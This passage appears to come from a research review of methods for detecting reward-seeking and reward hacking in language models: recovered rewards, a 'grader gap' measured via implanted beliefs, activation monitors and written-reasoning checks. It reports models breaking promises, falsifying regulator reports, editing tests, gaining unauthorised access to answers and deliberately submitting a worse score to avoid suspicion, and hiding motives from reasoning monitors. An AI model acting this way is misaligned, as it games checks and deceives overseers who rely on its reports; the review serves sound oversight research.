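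The features did best throughout, though the simple rule came fairly close for padding. Retraining the policies with a penalty on the flagged features supported the diagnosis. The refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly on harmful ones.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking itself. Beigi and colleagues write that it finds the signs of each kind of hacking without being told what to look for, but this is true only of the individual features. OpenAI could have supplied labelled examples for goblins only after noticing them.

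### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The unknown constant for each prompt is harmless, but other ambiguities are not. Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward model from each of 60 rounds of training and compared eight that classified text about equally well. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. They see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But it is a problem for anyone trying to identify an existing model's goal, since at most one of the eight descriptions can be exactly right.

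In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity by keeping a probability distribution over rewards, each a weighted sum of text features. Every weight starts out uncertain, and each batch of comparisons narrows the distribution. An auditor knows not to trust the inferred reward where uncertainty remains high, for instance on prompts unlike those in the data.

A narrow distribution can still hide an important ambiguity. Suppose that politeness and length always rise together in the data. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights but not the difference. Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution by treating the weights as independent, and that approximation can become narrow for both. In a simplified case, each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the sum is measured 99 times, each time with a noise variance of 1. The variance of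 each weight should then be about 0.5, but the approximation gives 0.01, which makes both weights look well determined.

Shaping also appears when researchers divide a score among the tokens of an answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives that, for models trained on example answers, the log-probability of each token equals a task reward plus a shaping term. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer to a sum is correct, a token early in the working can still get a high score because it makes a correct answer much more likely. Over the whole answer, the shaping terms cancel except for a constant that depends on the prompt.

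### The reward that trained the policy, or the policy's own goal

Beigi and colleagues describe their recovered reward as the objective that the model has "actually internalized", but they measure success by its agreement with the reward that trained the model. If a policy had learned a different goal, an accurate description of that goal would disagree with the training reward and so count as an error. Their experiments show that the method can recover a training signal from a policy that learned it well, but not that it can detect goal misgeneralization.

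Which of the two the method can find depends on the prompts. If researchers applied it to a CoinRun agent and used only levels from training, "get the coin" and "reach the wall" would fit the agent's behaviour equally well. On levels where the coin had been moved, something like "move right" would fit better. The same is true of a language model, except that nobody has a list of the situations in which its possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

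Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that training found the best policy for the reward. Suppose a reward model would score some odd answer very highly, but the starting model writes it so rarely that it never appeared during training. Training would hardly change the answer's probability, so its log-ratio would be close to zero. An overseer who relied on the recovered reward would miss this flaw, though a search of the reward model itself might find it. Leaving out such flaws is an advantage if the overseer cares only about what this policy learned.

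### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Behaviour gives even less evidence about the goal of a model that pursues its grader's approval. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that shares the developers' aims. The two would act differently if they believed that the grader rewarded something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore change that belief and observe how the model responds.

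Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users against the stated grader and explained that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on thousands of invented documents, as Anthropic did to give its model beliefs about reward-model biases. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

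A single belief was not enough to identify a model's goal. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that European law requires a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned of a grader's preference might follow it to please users, who presumably want good code too.

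Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party and train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and the users prefer its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The difference in how often the copies use the feature is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

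In this invented example, the feature is writing text in double quotes, which work exactly like single quotes in the Python programming language.

| Model | Double quotes when the grader prefers them | Double quotes when the users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly follows the users | 25% | 75% | −50 points |
| Has its own habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |

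A model that gave the grader and the users equal weight would also have a gap of 0, so the gap measures only which of the two has more influence.

Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare when a feature is already very common or very rare. A rise from 90% to 98% and a rise from 50% to 58% are both 8 points, but the first raises the odds from 9 to 49 and the second only from 1 to about 1.4. When averaging over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log odds, which is 1.69 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

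### The grader gap during an o3 training run

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a long reinforcement learning run for its reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the public version of o3. The researchers tested three coding style choices where a grader could reasonably prefer either option. They paired the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in every combination. This required training 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in total.

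Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in short Python problems. On two of the four main tasks it was smaller, and for some pairings it was uncertain or slightly negative.

Later checkpoints might be better at recalling and using the documents. The flat gaps between the other parties only partly rule this out. A model that weighs users and leadership equally shows no gap between them however well it remembers their preferences, but better recall would still widen an existing bias towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, longer reasoning and several others, and concluded that none accounted for the growth.

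### Promises kept for the grader

The earlier test used quotation marks, which are harmless, so the team repeated it with honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

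| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the higher rate. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. It nearly stopped breaking its promise when it learned that the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents also claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished.

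This makes ordinary honesty tests less reliable, because the late checkpoint might keep nearly all its promises and pass if it recognised that a test was grading honesty. The early and late checkpoints differed in the same way in a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Both results come from a single training run. The documents also describe dilemmas much like those in the test, which probably made the beliefs easier to apply than they would be in long, varied work. And the measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

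### Checking the measure on models with known tendencies

Nobody knows what o3 was pursuing, so the researchers also tested models whose tendencies they had some reason to know. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. On three other tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. If they are right, the change in the gap from one version of a model to the next is more informative than the sign of a single gap.

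Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on programming problems with a flawed reward. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The table gives the grader gap for one matter of style on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Before training to reward-hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
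| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b was more inclined to reward hack than Kimi K2.5, which fits these figures. The documents contain nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to aim for what graders reward.

The comparison isn't a perfect check, because a model can reward hack without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's research blog, gives the example of a model that has learned always to skip difficult tests. It could do this from habit, without any beliefs about a grader, and its grader gap might then be zero. That would be the correct result, but it would look like a failure of the measure.

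### What training on the documents may disturb

The researchers want to know about the original model, but they observe two altered copies. This matters because there are signs that the documents changed more than the intended beliefs. Some copies produced garbled text or failed to stop, and the researchers discarded those outputs. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promise much less often than the original model had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent in both.

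The design removes part of this problem. Both copies read about honesty and about finishing the task, so a general push towards honesty should lower both rates and largely cancel in the difference. But if the documents about the grader were more believable than those about the leadership, that difference would not cancel, and every gap would be biased towards the grader. This bias would make the gap grow during training only if later checkpoints were also more responsive to believable documents.

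The training recipe may also exaggerate how much the model reasons about graders. In early trials, models could answer questions about the invented facts but often failed to use them while coding. The researchers then dropped two safeguards from an earlier recipe, a tag at the start of each document and a share of ordinary text, which keep a model from bringing up implanted facts everywhere. The resulting gap shows how a model behaves when a belief about its grader is unusually prominent, and the same model might act on such beliefs less often in everyday use.

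Even then, the copies recalled the facts unreliably in some of the more complex tasks. A gap near zero could mean that a model is not trying to satisfy the grader, or that it did not recall the belief during the task. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish these explanations for an unfamiliar model. They also did not compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which would have tested directly for side effects.

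Chance differences between training runs seem a smaller concern. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so fully independent sets might vary more.

### Monitors on internal activations

Training dozens of altered copies takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't show whether a model is exploiting its grader in a particular answer. Reading the model's internal activations as it writes takes less. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that does this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then passed activations from the last four layers through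 sparse autoencoders and trained simple classifiers on the output to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all tokens and layers, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on held-out versions, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. Its average score generally rose with the share of these examples. They also compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. For versions trained with 5% reward-hacking examples, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91.

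When hacks are common, a monitor can get a high F1 score without telling them apart from honest answers. If GPT-4o judged 80% of a model's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The classifiers also learned to distinguish two versions of a model, not honest and dishonest answers by the same version, so they could be responding to anything that differed between the two sets of examples, such as subject or style. Comparing honest and hacked answers from a single version would be a better test.

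The monitor can raise an alarm before the answer is complete, but how early depends on the model. When Wilhelm and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start and then faded. In Qwen it rose towards the end, so stopping early would have missed much of the signal.

Activations can reveal what a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model could notice the grader and ignore it, so awareness alone doesn't show reward-seeking. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic altered the activations to suppress the representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is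 evidence that the representation helped to produce the behaviour.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it takes the least effort of any method. The reasoning sometimes includes a motive that could not be inferred from the reward or the action. A late o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number, alongside stray data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the imperfect score would probably have taken it for honest work.

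But models also act on motives they don't mention. Højmark and colleagues found that, in tests designed to tempt models, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without discussing the grader. Reasoning that does mention a grader can also be misleading, since it often has no clear connection to the final action.

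Training could make the omissions worse. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and the second may be easier to learn. If it still takes shortcuts in 10 of every 100 tasks but mentions 2 of them instead of 8, a developer who reads only the reasoning could wrongly conclude that its behaviour has greatly improved.

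Such a penalty turns the explanation into something the model can optimize. An overseer needs to check whether any part of the training reward depended on a model's stated reasons before treating them as evidence.
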